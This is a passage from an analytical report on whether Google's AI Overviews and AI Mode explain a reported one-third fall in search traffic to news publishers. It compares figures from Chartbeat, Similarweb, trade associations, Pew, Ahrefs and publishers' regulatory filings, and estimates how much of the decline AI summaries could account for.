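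In North America, though, search's share of page views fell too far for growth in total page views to be the only cause. The total would have had to grow by 75% for search to send as many page views at a 12% share as at 21%. Chartbeat describes total traffic across its network as steady. If the same is true of North America, page views from search there fell by about 43%, and even with 10% growth in the total they would have fallen by 37%. The evidence of a fall is weaker for Latin America, where growth of about 17% in total traffic would have offset the entire decline in search's share.

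The quarterly figures also show roughly when search's share fell in North America. Starting with the first quarter of 2025, it was 21%, 20%, 21%, 16%, 13%, 13% and 12%. The share was nearly flat for three quarters, then fell eight points over the next two. The 33% comparison ends in November 2025, in the middle of that drop.

Organic search could already have been shrinking before the autumn while Discover kept the total up. The regional series appears to include Discover, as Chartbeat's other search totals do, and its 21% for the third quarter of 2025 is close to the 19.03% that Tobitt reported for American and British sites with Discover included. The sharp drop in late 2025 is still a useful clue to the cause, since it came more than a year after AI Overviews launched in the United States and only a few months after AI Mode did.

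Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the second quarter of 2026* describes page views from search as "falling 5%" between quarters in Latin America, Southern Europe and Southeast Asia, but the figure refers to percentage points. In Latin America, search's share of page views fell from 28% to 23%, a relative fall of 18%.

Africa is the only region where search's share of page views was higher than a year before, but the gain depends on the starting quarter. The share fell from 51% in the first quarter of 2025 to 44% in the second and 41% in the third, so the year-on-year comparison starts from a low base. It was 41% in the first quarter of 2026, ten points lower than a year earlier, before it jumped to 48% and settled at 46%. Chartbeat gives no reason for the jump. Google had put AI Overviews in more than 200 countries and territories by May 2025, presumably including most of Africa,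 so the rise is hard to explain if the feature's mere availability drives readers away. It is easier to explain if Google shows overviews less often in the languages or on the subjects that African readers search for, but that can't be tested with the regional data.

Chartbeat has attributed the falls at least partly to AI. Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the fourth quarter of 2025*, which reports a drop in Central Asia from 53% to 45% in three months, calls the general decline "likely a result of AI's growing impact on search". Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the first quarter of 2026* softens this to "likely due in part". Neither release offers evidence for the claim beyond the decline itself. The second release also names the Middle East as one of the two regions with the steepest falls, but later, just before it mentions AI, it exempts the Middle East from the decline.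 The exemption appears to be left over from the previous quarter's release, where it was correct.

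## Traffic figures from other firms, publishers and Google

Similarweb estimates website visits from a sample of internet users and other data, so it can cover sites that have never installed Chartbeat's script. Its estimates are less exact than Chartbeat's counts, but they are independent of Chartbeat's data and show organic search visits separately.

*Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, August 2026) reports, using Similarweb data, that organic search sent the 50 biggest US news sites 42% fewer visits in July 2026 than in July 2024. Chartbeat's Publisher Playbook implies a fall of about 52% for Chartbeat's own customers between the same two months. Both two-year falls are well above a third.

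Tobitt also gives the one-year and three-year changes for the 20 biggest sites. These are enough to work out the level in each July, though only approximately, because the published percentages are whole numbers.

| Organic search visits (July 2023 = 100) | Ten biggest sites | 11th to 20th biggest |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 100 |
| July 2024 | 129 | 157 |
| July 2025 | 106 | 102 |
| July 2026 | 89 | 85 |

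Search visits to the ten biggest sites rose by about 29% before they began to fall. Chartbeat's American figures imply a similar rise, 26% between May 2023 and November 2024. So the high base behind the 33% figure was real and not a quirk of Chartbeat's software. It also wasn't confined to the month of the election, although July 2024 was a busy month for news, with the shooting of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race.

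The firms' figures differ most for the latest year. Search referrals measured by Chartbeat fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, while search visits measured by Similarweb fell 16% at the ten biggest American sites and 17% at the next ten. Part of the gap comes from Tobitt's choice of the biggest sites of July 2026, which leaves out any site that lost most of its traffic and dropped off the list. Chartbeat's breakdown by size also shows large sites losing much less than small ones. The choice of sites may not explain the whole gap, but the 40% fall may not apply to a publisher as large as the *New York Times*.

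Changes in search traffic varied widely between sites. Search visits to CNN fell 61% in two years, from 124.4 million a month to 48.4 million. Search visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by independent writers, nearly quadrupled in three years.

Similarweb's data, like Chartbeat's January figures, does not explain why traffic from sources other than search also fell. Total visits to the 50 sites fell 37%, from 4.9 billion to 3.1 billion. Search supplied about 32% of visits in July 2024, so visits from all other sources must have fallen by about a third. Generative AI services such as ChatGPT sent only 0.4% of visits on average, far too little to replace what search used to send.

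### Counts of all visits

Several widely quoted figures cover visits to a site from all sources. They are a weak test of the reported 33% fall in Google search referrals, because a newspaper can also lose visits when readers stop using Facebook or get tired of politics.

*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), published by Axios, charts Similarweb data on American traffic to top news sites. Visits fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, a 30% drop over 21 months, measured from the peak. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts the sample at roughly 100 sites.

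The unit of the 47.6 million figure is unclear. It can't be a monthly total for the 100 sites, because the *New York Times* alone had 406.3 million visits in July 2026, according to Similarweb. If it were a daily total, the 100 sites would have had about 1.5 billion visits in August, only half as many as Tobitt's 50 sites had in July. If it were a monthly average per site, the group would have had 4.8 billion visits, which seems too high, since the sites outside Tobitt's 50 would need about 33 million each. The percentage is usable if the unit was the same at the start and end of the period, but the 47.6 million is not a reliable figure for the size of the American news audience.

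TechCentral.ie's *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year* reports Ipsos data showing that none of the top 20 sites gained traffic over 12 months. It gives a smaller annual decline, 13%, for the United States. In Chartbeat's November-to-November comparison, however, American sites lost more than European ones. Either Britain differs from the rest of Europe or the pattern changed in 2026, but it is hard to tell which because the measurements come from different firms.

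In 2025, Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* reported Similarweb figures showing that visits fell about 30% in a year at CNN and about 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost. The story presents these figures as evidence of the effect of AI summaries, but they cover visits from all sources and only three well-known sites.

### Two trade associations count search referrals

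The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), which represents British publishers, commissioned a study that isolates organic Google search. Reeves (2026) reports in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that the study covered eight large publishing groups, 147 domains and 10.8 billion page views over six months. This was about 80% of the groups' traffic, because the study left out pages with few views. Search referrals fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025.

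From that, Reeves projects that page views from Google will halve by the third quarter of 2027 "if this trajectory is sustained". The arithmetic is right. The third quarter of 2027 is ten quarters after the first quarter of 2025, so:

(1 − 0.071)^10 = 0.929^10 ≈ 0.48

Referrals would be 52% lower, and they would have passed the halfway mark during that last quarter.

The trajectory is a weak point because it is based on one change between two quarters. Search traffic varies with the seasons, and the study has no data from the second quarter of 2024 for comparison. Its breakdown by subject looks seasonal. Search visits rose 37% for sport and 22% for travel, and fell 23% for finance and business after a first quarter that included Britain's January deadline for tax returns. Applied to sport, the method used to project the halving would give an implausible 23 times as many search visits by the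 third quarter of 2027.

The projection also depends on the type of publisher. News publishers in the study lost about 5% of their search referrals in the quarter, while consumer and business titles lost 18%. At those rates, news publishers wouldn't lose half their search referrals until the third quarter of 2028, but the other titles would have done so by the first quarter of 2026, before Reeves's article appeared in July 2026. Publishers must have known by then whether the projection was on course, and a comparison of the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 would have been far more useful than the projection.

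The breakdown by type of article is more useful. Guides and how-to articles lost more than 20% of their Google referrals and reportage lost 4%, while opinion pieces gained 4%. Season could affect some of this too, but it's less obvious why readers would want fewer guides and more opinion pieces in the spring. The pattern fits the idea that AI summaries can replace recipes and instructions more easily than opinion columns.

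A 7.1% quarterly fall would come to about 26% over a year if it continued. That is compatible with Chartbeat's figures, since it lies between the 17% fall for European sites and the 33% fall worldwide, but it relies on the same shaky extrapolation.

Digital Content Next (DCN), an American association of about 40 publishing companies, collected Google search referrals from 19 members for eight weeks in May and June 2025. It compared each week with the same week a year earlier, which avoided the seasonal problem. The sample had 12 news companies and seven non-news companies, according to Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*. Kint (2025), in *Facts*, gives the median change as −10%, with −7% for news brands and −14% for the others.

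Both accounts make the result sound worse than it was. Kint, who runs DCN, writes that referrals fell 10% "over just eight weeks", which suggests that the loss built up in two months, but the 10% is the drop from a year earlier. Most losses were between 1% and 25%, and Digiday's headline uses the top of that range.

Timing explains much of the gap between DCN's 7% median fall for news and Chartbeat's 33%. DCN's base was May and June 2024, several months before the election, and its survey ended before the steep drop that Chartbeat recorded in late 2025. Chartbeat's fall for the year to July 2025 was 20%, which is closer to DCN's figure. The methods also differ, since a median counts every company equally while the biggest sites dominate Chartbeat's pooled total.

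Both associations have an interest in reporting a loss. Kint's article calls on Google to pay for content and on the courts to restrict how it uses publishers' pages, and it appeared while an American judge was deciding on remedies in an antitrust case against Google. Members that had lost traffic also had more reason to answer the survey. Yet both associations found smaller falls than Chartbeat did. If their figures overstate the losses, the true losses in the first half of 2025 were quite modest, and most of the 33% fall came later.

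### The shift from search to Discover

PPC Land's *News publishers lose half their Google Search traffic in two years* reports figures for more than 400 publishers from NewzDash, which sells search-tracking tools to news publishers. Ordinary search made up 51.10% of the publishers' mobile traffic from Google in 2023 and 27.42% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while Discover's share rose from 37.03% to 67.51%.

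PPC Land's article explains further down that these figures are shares of the traffic from Google, so the headline doesn't follow from them. If Discover visits had stayed at their 2023 level, search visits would have fallen by about 71%. If Discover visits had grown to 3.4 times that level, search visits wouldn't have fallen at all. The NewzDash shares are consistent with both cases and anything in between.

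The NewzDash shares are more informative when combined with a count of referrals. During 2025, search's share fell only slightly, from 28.23% in the first quarter to 27.42% in the fourth, while Discover's rose from 65.50% to 67.51%. Search therefore lost about 6% relative to Discover. Chartbeat found that Discover referrals fell 21% between November 2024 and November 2025. If the NewzDash publishers lost Discover visits at that rate, their search visits fell by about 26%. The periods don't match exactly, but the result is fairly close to Chartbeat's 33%.

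The two firms disagree about 2024. NewzDash found that search's share fell from 51.10% to 32.21% that year as Discover surged, while Chartbeat found that search grew faster than Discover between May 2023 and November 2024. The election probably explains some of the difference, because it raised search traffic in November 2024. NewzDash also counts only mobile traffic, where Discover is strongest, and its sample may include more publishers that write for Discover. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sending More Discover Traffic But Less Search Traffic To Publishers* (2024), an earlier NewzDash analysis used 8.1 billion clicks from Search Console, where Google itself separates search from Discover. Chartbeat has to infer which visits came from Discover. If it counted too many Discover visits as search in 2024, some of the search growth it found that year was really Discover growth,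 though Similarweb's data also shows search visits rising.

### What publishers have told investors and regulators

Publicly traded companies have to be careful about what they tell shareholders. Their executives have an incentive to blame Google for a bad quarter, but also to reassure investors that the business can cope.

Organic Google referrals to Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and other technology, games and health sites, fell by about 37%, according to Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (November 2026). This search figure, presumably a comparison with the year before, is close to Chartbeat's 40% for the year to July 2026. A year earlier, Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, had described the company's exposure to AI search as limited and stable, according to StockStory's *The top 5 analyst questions from Ziff Davis's Q3 earnings call* (2025).

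Shah had told investors that about 35% of revenue came from advertising on the company's own websites and that about 40% of that depended on search, according to PPC Land's *Ziff Davis writes off $54.8m on health media*. Search visits therefore supported about 14% of revenue. If the advertising falls in line with the visits, losing 37% of them would cost the company roughly 5% of its revenue.

People Inc., the magazine publisher formerly called Dotdash Meredith, reported an even larger change. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told investors in November 2025 that Google search had fallen from 54% of the company's traffic to 24%, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. These are shares again, but total traffic would have had to more than double for search visits to hold steady, so the company almost certainly lost many of them. Its digital advertising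 revenue fell only 3% in the quarter. Earlier that year, the company had said that AI Overviews appeared on roughly a third of the search results related to its content, PPC Land reported, compared with Newman's figure of about 10% for US searches in general.

Neither company is mainly a news publisher, so their losses can't confirm a figure for news. But they are consistent with the AOP and DCN results, in which consumer titles lost more than newspapers.

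Teads, an advertising company with thousands of publishers in its network, reported that page views across those publishers fell 10–15% in the third quarter of 2025. Its chief executive blamed AI summaries. The figure covers all page views, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came through search.

Publishers have reported much larger falls to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, said click-through rates fell by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Digiday reported that the Professional Publishers Association cited a lifestyle publisher whose click-through rate for a search about getting rid of an insect dropped from 5.1% to 0.6%, a fall of 88%.

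These rates are for selected searches, and a publisher appealing to a regulator will select the worst ones. A site could lose 88% of its clicks from one search about insects with little effect on its total traffic. The cases show how bad the effect can get when a summary answers the question completely. They aren't comparable with the 33% fall, which covers every search that led to a site in the panel.

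### Google's account

Google denies that its AI features have caused a general fall in traffic. Reid (2025) wrote in an August post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, that total organic clicks from Google Search to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid also said that the average click had become more valuable and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year before, those after which the reader doesn't quickly return to the results. Reid called other firms' reports of dramatic declines in total traffic inaccurate.

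Google sees every click on its results page, so it's better placed than anyone to know the total. But it has as strong an interest in reporting stability as publishers have in reporting a loss, because it faces publishers' lawsuits and, since December 2025, a European Commission investigation into its use of their content. The post contained no figures that an outsider could check. "Relatively stable" could cover a fall of several percent, and Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out that Google didn't disclose how many searches lead to a click.

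Reid said that people were searching more than ever and that total clicks had stayed about the same. Together, these statements imply that the average search produced fewer clicks, as one would expect if AI Overviews make people less likely to click.

Reid has partly conceded this, saying in Search Engine Journal that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone finds a fact and leaves at once. That may well be so, and those visits are worth less than others. But the publisher still shows an advertisement to someone who stays for ten seconds, and some of those people see a headline and read on. Removing short visits would also raise the average quality of clicks even if no reader stayed longer. If a site gets 100 clicks, 60 of them quality clicks, and then loses 20 short visits, the quality share rises from 60% to 75% while traffic falls by a fifth. Helen Havlak, publisher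 of The Verge, told NPR that its internal data did not support Google's claim about higher quality.

The post appeared in early August 2025, so it does not cover the rest of the year, when Chartbeat's figures fell most sharply.

Google's tone didn't change much in 2026. In June it said it had put more links inside its AI answers and added previews of the linked sites, according to *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (Hutchinson, 2026). In September, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google disputed the use of referrals as a measure after a study found that AI Overviews had reduced Wikipedia's search referrals. Nick Fox, the senior vice president responsible for search, told the BBC that from Google's point of view "the web is thriving".

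Google says it sends billions of clicks to websites every day, including billions a week from its AI features. Search Engine Journal noted in July 2026 that the two figures can't be compared without exact numbers. The AI share would be about 3% if Google sent two billion AI clicks a week and nine billion clicks a day in total, but 64% if it sent nine billion AI clicks a week and two billion clicks a day in total.

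### How a stable total can hide a loss for news

Google and Chartbeat could both be right, because Google describes clicks to all websites and Chartbeat counts visits to publishers. Suppose news sites receive 50 of every 1,000 clicks that Google sends. If they lose 33% of those, or 16.5 clicks, the other sites need to gain only 1.7% on their 950 to keep the total unchanged. The true share of clicks that goes to news isn't public, but even if it were 10%, the other sites would need to gain less than 4%.

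Google has acknowledged that some types of site were getting more clicks and others fewer, according to Roth in *Google swears it isn’t destroying the web with AI search*. If that shift explains publishers' losses, other sites must have gained clicks. They can't be the magazines and technology sites in the AOP and DCN samples, which lost more than newspapers did. Substack is a plausible candidate, and forums, video sites and shops could be others.

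Traffic to the wider web is consistent with stable clicks from Google. Axios' *Web rot rising* (2026) reports that visits to a larger group of websites rose 1.8% between November 2024 and November 2025, the same two months as Chartbeat's comparison. Excluding sites less than five years old, visits fell 1.6%, so newer sites were taking visits from established ones. In November 2026, *Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported a decline from an earlier peak but little change outside the 100 biggest sites. Both counts cover all visits, so they can't confirm that Google's clicks were stable, but they make it hard to argue that publishers' losses simply reflect people abandoning the web.

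Google could settle most of this argument by publishing monthly clicks to news sites since early 2024, split by country and by whether an AI Overview appeared. Kint similarly asked in 2025 for auditable click-through rates for AI Overviews by type of query, subject and region. Google has instead given each site owner data about that owner's own site. iSocialWeb's *Search Console now blocks AI Overviews* (2026) called the first Search Console reports frustrating because they left out clicks. Google has since added click counts, so a newspaper can see how many readers the AI features sent it, but not how many people read the summary and went no further, or which sites received the clicks that it used to get.

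## How searchers behave when an AI summary appears

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app on their devices, which can record what people do after they see an AI summary.

The app recorded every web address participants visited in March 2025, but not what Google's results pages looked like. Pew therefore repeated the searches between 7 and 17 April and noted which produced an AI summary. Of the 68,879 searches, 12,593 (18%) did.

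| What the person did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Most of the others searched again or went to a site that wasn't on the page. Counting both kinds of click, people clicked a link on 9% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one, so the rate was 40% lower when a summary appeared.

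The 1% figure is approximate. Pew collected only the first three links in each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary.

### Google's objection

Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew had used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic. Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* added several criticisms of its own, which vary a good deal in quality.

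The weakest objection is that Pew looked at a tiny fraction of the almost 500 billion searches Google handles each month. A sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, which is why a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well for a country as for a city. A better objection would be that all the searches came from 900 people, so a few heavy users could affect the result, though they would have to be very unusual to produce a gap as wide as 8% against 15%. The article also cites margins of error of up to 13.7 percentage points, but those are for separate age groups, and Pew's comparison doesn't divide people by age.

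The delay between March and April is a flaw because Google changes which searches get a summary, so Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. But errors of this kind usually make two groups look more alike. Suppose a fifth of the searches in the summary group had no summary when the person saw the page, and people clicked on 15% of those pages. The click rate on the other four-fifths would then be (8 − 0.2 × 15) ÷ 0.8, or about 6%, and the true gap would be wider than the one Pew reported.

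Google also said it had not seen significant drops in total web traffic. That could be true even if Pew is right, because a 40% loss of clicks on 18% of searches is a loss of about 7% overall, which people could offset by searching more.

### Would those searches have produced clicks anyway?

The bigger problem with Pew's comparison is that the two groups contain different kinds of search. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches beginning with a question word and 53% of those with ten words or more, but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types a newspaper's name wants to visit its site, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a cup may not have wanted to visit any site. Google answered many such questions on its own page long before AI Overviews.

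This selection problem can create a large gap even if summaries have no effect. For example, four equally common searches might lead to a click 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of the time. If Google puts a summary on the first, the click rate is 2% with a summary and 6% without. If Google then adds a summary to the second, the click rate without a summary rises to 7%, although searchers haven't changed their behaviour.

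Something like this seems to have happened in 2025. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the click-through rate on informational searches without overviews rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during the year, and thinks the searches still without overviews come more from people who intend to click. Semrush, which sells search-data tools, found that overviews often appeared on searches that already produced few clicks, and that clicks on the same search terms rose slightly after the overviews arrived, according to Relevance. The Semrush result counts against treating Pew's gap as a measure of the clicks lost to summaries.

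Ahrefs, another search-data company, avoided part of the problem by using figures from before AI Overviews existed. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) compared 150,000 search terms that had an overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that didn't. The figures below are average desktop click-through rates for the top-ranked page.

| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
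|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% | −78% |
| Without an overview | 7.6% | 3.9% | −49% |

The two groups had almost the same click-through rate in 2023, so the later gap isn't because Google chose terms that already got few clicks. Law assumes that, without overviews, the first group's rate would have fallen by the same proportion as the second's, to about 3.7%. The actual rate was 58% lower than that. Ahrefs used the same method in April 2025 and estimated a loss of 34.5%.

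This is much better evidence than a plain comparison of searches with and without summaries, but it isn't an experiment. Google chose which search terms got an overview and may have favoured those where people were losing interest in clicking for other reasons. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which the loss was about 40%.

In Law's results, the click-through rate for the comparison terms halved even though no AI Overview appeared on the page. By Law's method, the overview terms, which lost 5.7 percentage points, would have lost about 3.5 without AI Overviews. Law mentions other features that answer people on Google's page, such as featured snippets (short extracts from a website) and boxes of local results. Whatever the cause, publishers could have lost a lot of clicks over those two years on searches that never showed an overview.

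The 58% loss of clicks applies only to the page ranked first. The loss was 46.4% for the page ranked third, 30.5% for the sixth and 19.4% for the tenth, so a newspaper whose links usually rank lower would lose a smaller share of its clicks.

Studies by other firms mostly give similar figures. Brooker's *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (2025) describes a study by Authoritas, a search-analysis company, which found that British publishers' click-through rates were almost 50% lower when an overview appeared. The study was part of a complaint to the Competition and Markets Authority, so it comes from one side of a dispute. Seer Interactive's most recent update, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), covers 5.47 million search terms for 53 brands. Seer had expected click-through rates to keep falling in 2026, but the decline levelled off in the first months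 of the year.

### The *Daily Mail*'s 89%

The 89% drop that DMG Media reported to the British regulator is much higher than any of these figures. According to DMG Media's *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, the *Daily Mail*'s desktop click-through rate in Britain was 25.23% when it ranked in the top ten and no overview appeared, and 2.79% when an overview appeared with a visible *Daily Mail* link. The rate on British mobile phones was 87% lower with an overview. In America, it was 85% lower on desktop and 87% lower on mobile.

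The 89% fall that DMG Media reports is a difference between different searches made during the same six weeks of summer 2025. The 25.23% click-through rate also looks too high for ordinary articles. The same submission cites research in which click-through rates for top-ten results range from 2.4% to 27.6%, depending on position, so an average of 25.23% would mean that the *Daily Mail* was in first place nearly all the time. More likely, the figure includes people who typed "Daily Mail" into Google to reach the site, as DMG Media says many of its regular readers do. Those people almost always click, and Google has little reason to show them a summary. If so, much of the 89% comes from comparing them with people who were looking for an answer.

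Even if overviews caused the whole 89% drop in clicks, the site would have lost only about 12% of its search visits. Overviews appeared for nearly 14% of the British search terms that DMG Media tracked, and 0.14 × 0.89 is about 12%, assuming those terms normally brought an average number of clicks. Carly Steven, the *Daily Mail*'s director of search, told a conference in October 2025 that the loss had not been catastrophic for traffic because overviews didn't appear on many of the terms that matter to the paper, according to Briefly's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*. About three months earlier, DMG Media had warned in its submission to the regulator that Google might soon send publishers no traffic at all.

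DMG Media also disputes Google's claim that AI Overviews send better visitors. It compared its top 100 articles that had overviews with its top 100 that didn't, and found that visitors to the first group stayed for less time and were more likely to leave immediately. But the two groups contain different articles, and an article that answers a simple question probably never kept readers for long.

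### How often summaries appear

Newman's figure of about 10% for the share of American searches that show an AI summary was somewhat low when the Reuters Institute published it, and is now far out of date. Companies that track search results disagree about the share, but all report a large increase.

| Company | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 | Winter 2025–26 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | 6.49% (January) | 24.61% (July) | 15.69% (November) | about 48% |
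| Similarweb | – | 12–15% | – | about 43% |
| BrightEdge | 31% (February) | – | 48% (February) | – |

The Semrush figures for 2025 and both BrightEdge figures come from SQ Magazine. The July 2026 figures come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026), and DesignRush reports Similarweb's dip to 12% in mid-2025. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* gives Similarweb's estimate for the United States alone as nearly four in ten searches.

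Some of the disagreement arises because a share of search terms is different from a share of searches. Nearly 60% of the terms in Semrush's 2025 study had 100 or fewer searches a month. Rare searches tend to be long and specific, which makes a summary more likely, while millions of people type the name of a website and get no summary. A list that counts each term once therefore tends to overstate how often people see summaries. BrightEdge's starting figure is much higher, possibly because its list has more of the questions its business customers care about.

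Most of the growth in AI overviews came after the year in which referrals fell 33%. By Semrush's count, overviews were less common in November 2025 than in July, although Chartbeat recorded its steepest losses in the second half of the year. If overviews caused those losses, it must have been because they became longer or more useful, since Google wasn't showing them on more searches.

### Whether hard news is still exempt

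In May 2025, Jaffer Zaidi, Google's vice president of news partnerships, told a publishers' congress that AI Overviews "are purposefully not triggered for hard news queries", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026). Data from that period mostly supports his claim. Search Engine Journal reported that NewzDash found overviews on only 3.9% of trending news searches in January 2025.

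The exemption for news searches was always narrower than it sounds. DMG Media says Google counts a search as news when the results include a Top Stories box. A story usually stops trending after six to nine hours, and DMG Media found that overviews then replaced Top Stories. Someone who looks up yesterday's court case may therefore get a summary, even though most people would call that a news search. DMG Media also found overviews above Top Stories for entertainment news.

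By March 2026, AI Overviews appeared on 5.38% of searches about breaking news and major headlines, 14.40% for national news and 16.86% for world news, according to NewzDash figures reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026). The share was 24.19% for entertainment, 36.58% for business and 60.51% for health. An Australian study announced in May by the ADM+S Centre (2026) found overviews on nearly half of the political and news searches it examined. That is several times NewzDash's figure for national news, probably because the study included background questions about politics as well as the day's headlines.

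The exemption had clearly weakened by July. Google had started putting Top Stories inside some overviews, which Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, took as a sign that it was increasingly using them to summarise breaking news. Shehata (2026), in *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, gives NewzDash's count. Among trending news searches with Top Stories, 15.5% in the United States and 17.46% in Britain had the box inside an overview. For breaking news and major headlines the American figure was 11.19%. That is already twice the 5.38% from March, and it leaves out any page where an overview sat above a separate Top Stories box. (The March figure also includes searches without Top Stories, so the two don't match exactly.)

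The new layout might help publishers, since their headlines are no longer below a long summary. Shehata, who founded NewzDash, thinks so but has no click data to prove it.

Newman was right that Google largely kept overviews away from hard news in 2025, but that doesn't hold for late 2026. Overviews can have had little direct effect on searches for breaking stories during the year of the one-third fall. MediaPost's *AI Winks At News* reports a Define Media Group study in which visits from Google to breaking news rose 103%, while visits to other content fell. That growth came mainly from Discover, so it doesn't show that breaking news gained visits from search.

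### Why weather and horoscopes lose more

Weather pages and TV guides mostly supply single facts, so once Google shows the fact on its own page, readers have no reason to visit the publisher's site. Horoscopes are slightly longer, but they are easy to summarise, and few readers compare astrologers. Reports of new events are harder to replace because the facts are still coming in and readers may want the detail or trust a particular newspaper.

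Lifestyle guides fall in between. The advice article about insects that the PPA described to the regulator lost most of its clicks, even though it stayed on the first page of results and appeared about as often as before. That rules out two of the usual alternative explanations, fewer searches and a large drop in ranking. Readers of such an article want its four or five steps, not its introduction, photographs or advertisements, and a summary can list those steps.

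These pages help pay for expensive reporting, so a fall in visits to a newspaper's TV guide can leave less money for its political desk, even when its political coverage loses no readers.

### How much of a one-third fall could summaries explain?

The effect of AI Overviews on a site's search visits depends on the share of its clicks that would come from searches with an overview and the proportion of those clicks that the overview removes.

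loss = *s* × *L*

Multiplying Newman's 10% by Law's 58% gives a loss of about 6%. To lose 33% at Law's rate, a site would need to get 57% of its search clicks from searches with an overview.

Because many countries already had overviews in the base month, the calculation for a fall over one year has to compare the clicks left at the end with the clicks left at the start:

fall = 1 − (1 − *s*₁ × *L*₁) ÷ (1 − *s*₀ × *L*₀)

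Here 0 marks the start of the year and 1 the end. None of the companies published figures for exactly the two Novembers, so the table uses the nearest ones.

| Source for the share of searches | Share at start and end | Clicks lost on those searches | Fall over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | 6.49% to 15.69% | 58% throughout | 6% |
| Semrush | 6.49% to 15.69% | 34.5%, rising to 58% | 7% |
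| DMG Media's American terms | 7.5% to 20.9% | 87% throughout | 12% |
| BrightEdge | 31% to 48% | 58% throughout | 12% |
| BrightEdge | 31% to 48% | 34.5%, rising to 58% | 19% |

None of the rows comes close to 33%, and the last one assumes both the highest estimate of how common overviews were and a large rise in the share of clicks each one removed. The possible effect is smaller still for breaking news, where publishers would lose less than 5% of visits even if overviews removed 89% of clicks on the 5.38% of searches that had them in March 2026. Health pages are at the other extreme. NewzDash's two surveys found that overviews rose from 29.6% of health searches to 60.51%, which would reduce visits by about 22% at Law's rate of loss.

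The fall would be larger in a country where overviews arrived during the year, because their share there started at zero. It would then be 9% using Semrush's November figure and 28% using BrightEdge's.

This estimate is an illustration, not a strict upper limit. A site that publishes mostly guides gets far more than the average share of its clicks from the kinds of search that show overviews. Overviews may also have taught people to expect an answer on Google's page, so that they click less even when there is no summary, which would help explain why clicks on Law's comparison terms halved. Other errors make the estimate too high, since 58% is the loss for the top-ranked page only and clicks on links inside the overview are left out. Still, anyone who attributes the whole one-third fall to AI Overviews has to explain the other 14 to 27 percentage points.

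### Searches that end without a click

Zero-click rates cover all searches, whether or not a summary appears. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) found that 68.01% of American searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60.45% in 2024. The share that ended in a click therefore fell from 39.55% to 31.99%, a relative drop of about 19%.

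SparkToro, an audience-research company, calls AI Overviews "almost certainly" the main cause of the rise in zero-click searches, but its own figures don't fully support this. It says that overviews appeared on more than 20% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by nearly 60%, which would reduce total clicks by about 12%. The 2024 data also came from Datos and the 2026 data from Similarweb, so some of the change may reflect differences between their groups of users. The zero-click rate had already risen from about 45% in 2016 to 60% in 2024, mostly before AI Overviews existed.

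The zero-click rate can rise without websites losing visits. If someone who used to search once and click now searches twice and clicks once, that person's zero-click rate goes from zero to 50%, but the website still gets one visit. SparkToro found that people were more likely to follow one search with another than in 2024. But its click figures include clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as YouTube, so they could hide a larger loss for ordinary links.

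Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb* says Similarweb found that the zero-click rate for news rose from 56% to 69% after AI Overviews launched. Overviews alone can't easily explain that rise, because few news searches had one. NewzDash later found overviews on 14% of national news searches. If overviews had removed every click from that share of news searches, the rate would have risen by only about six points. Either Similarweb counts many background questions as news, or something besides overviews kept people from clicking.

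### Clicks from AI Mode

AI Mode launched a few months before the steep drop in late 2025, so it is a likely cause. The few available figures suggest that people rarely click there. DMG Media cites American research from 2025 in which 4.5% of AI Mode sessions led to a click, compared with 24% of Google search sessions in general.

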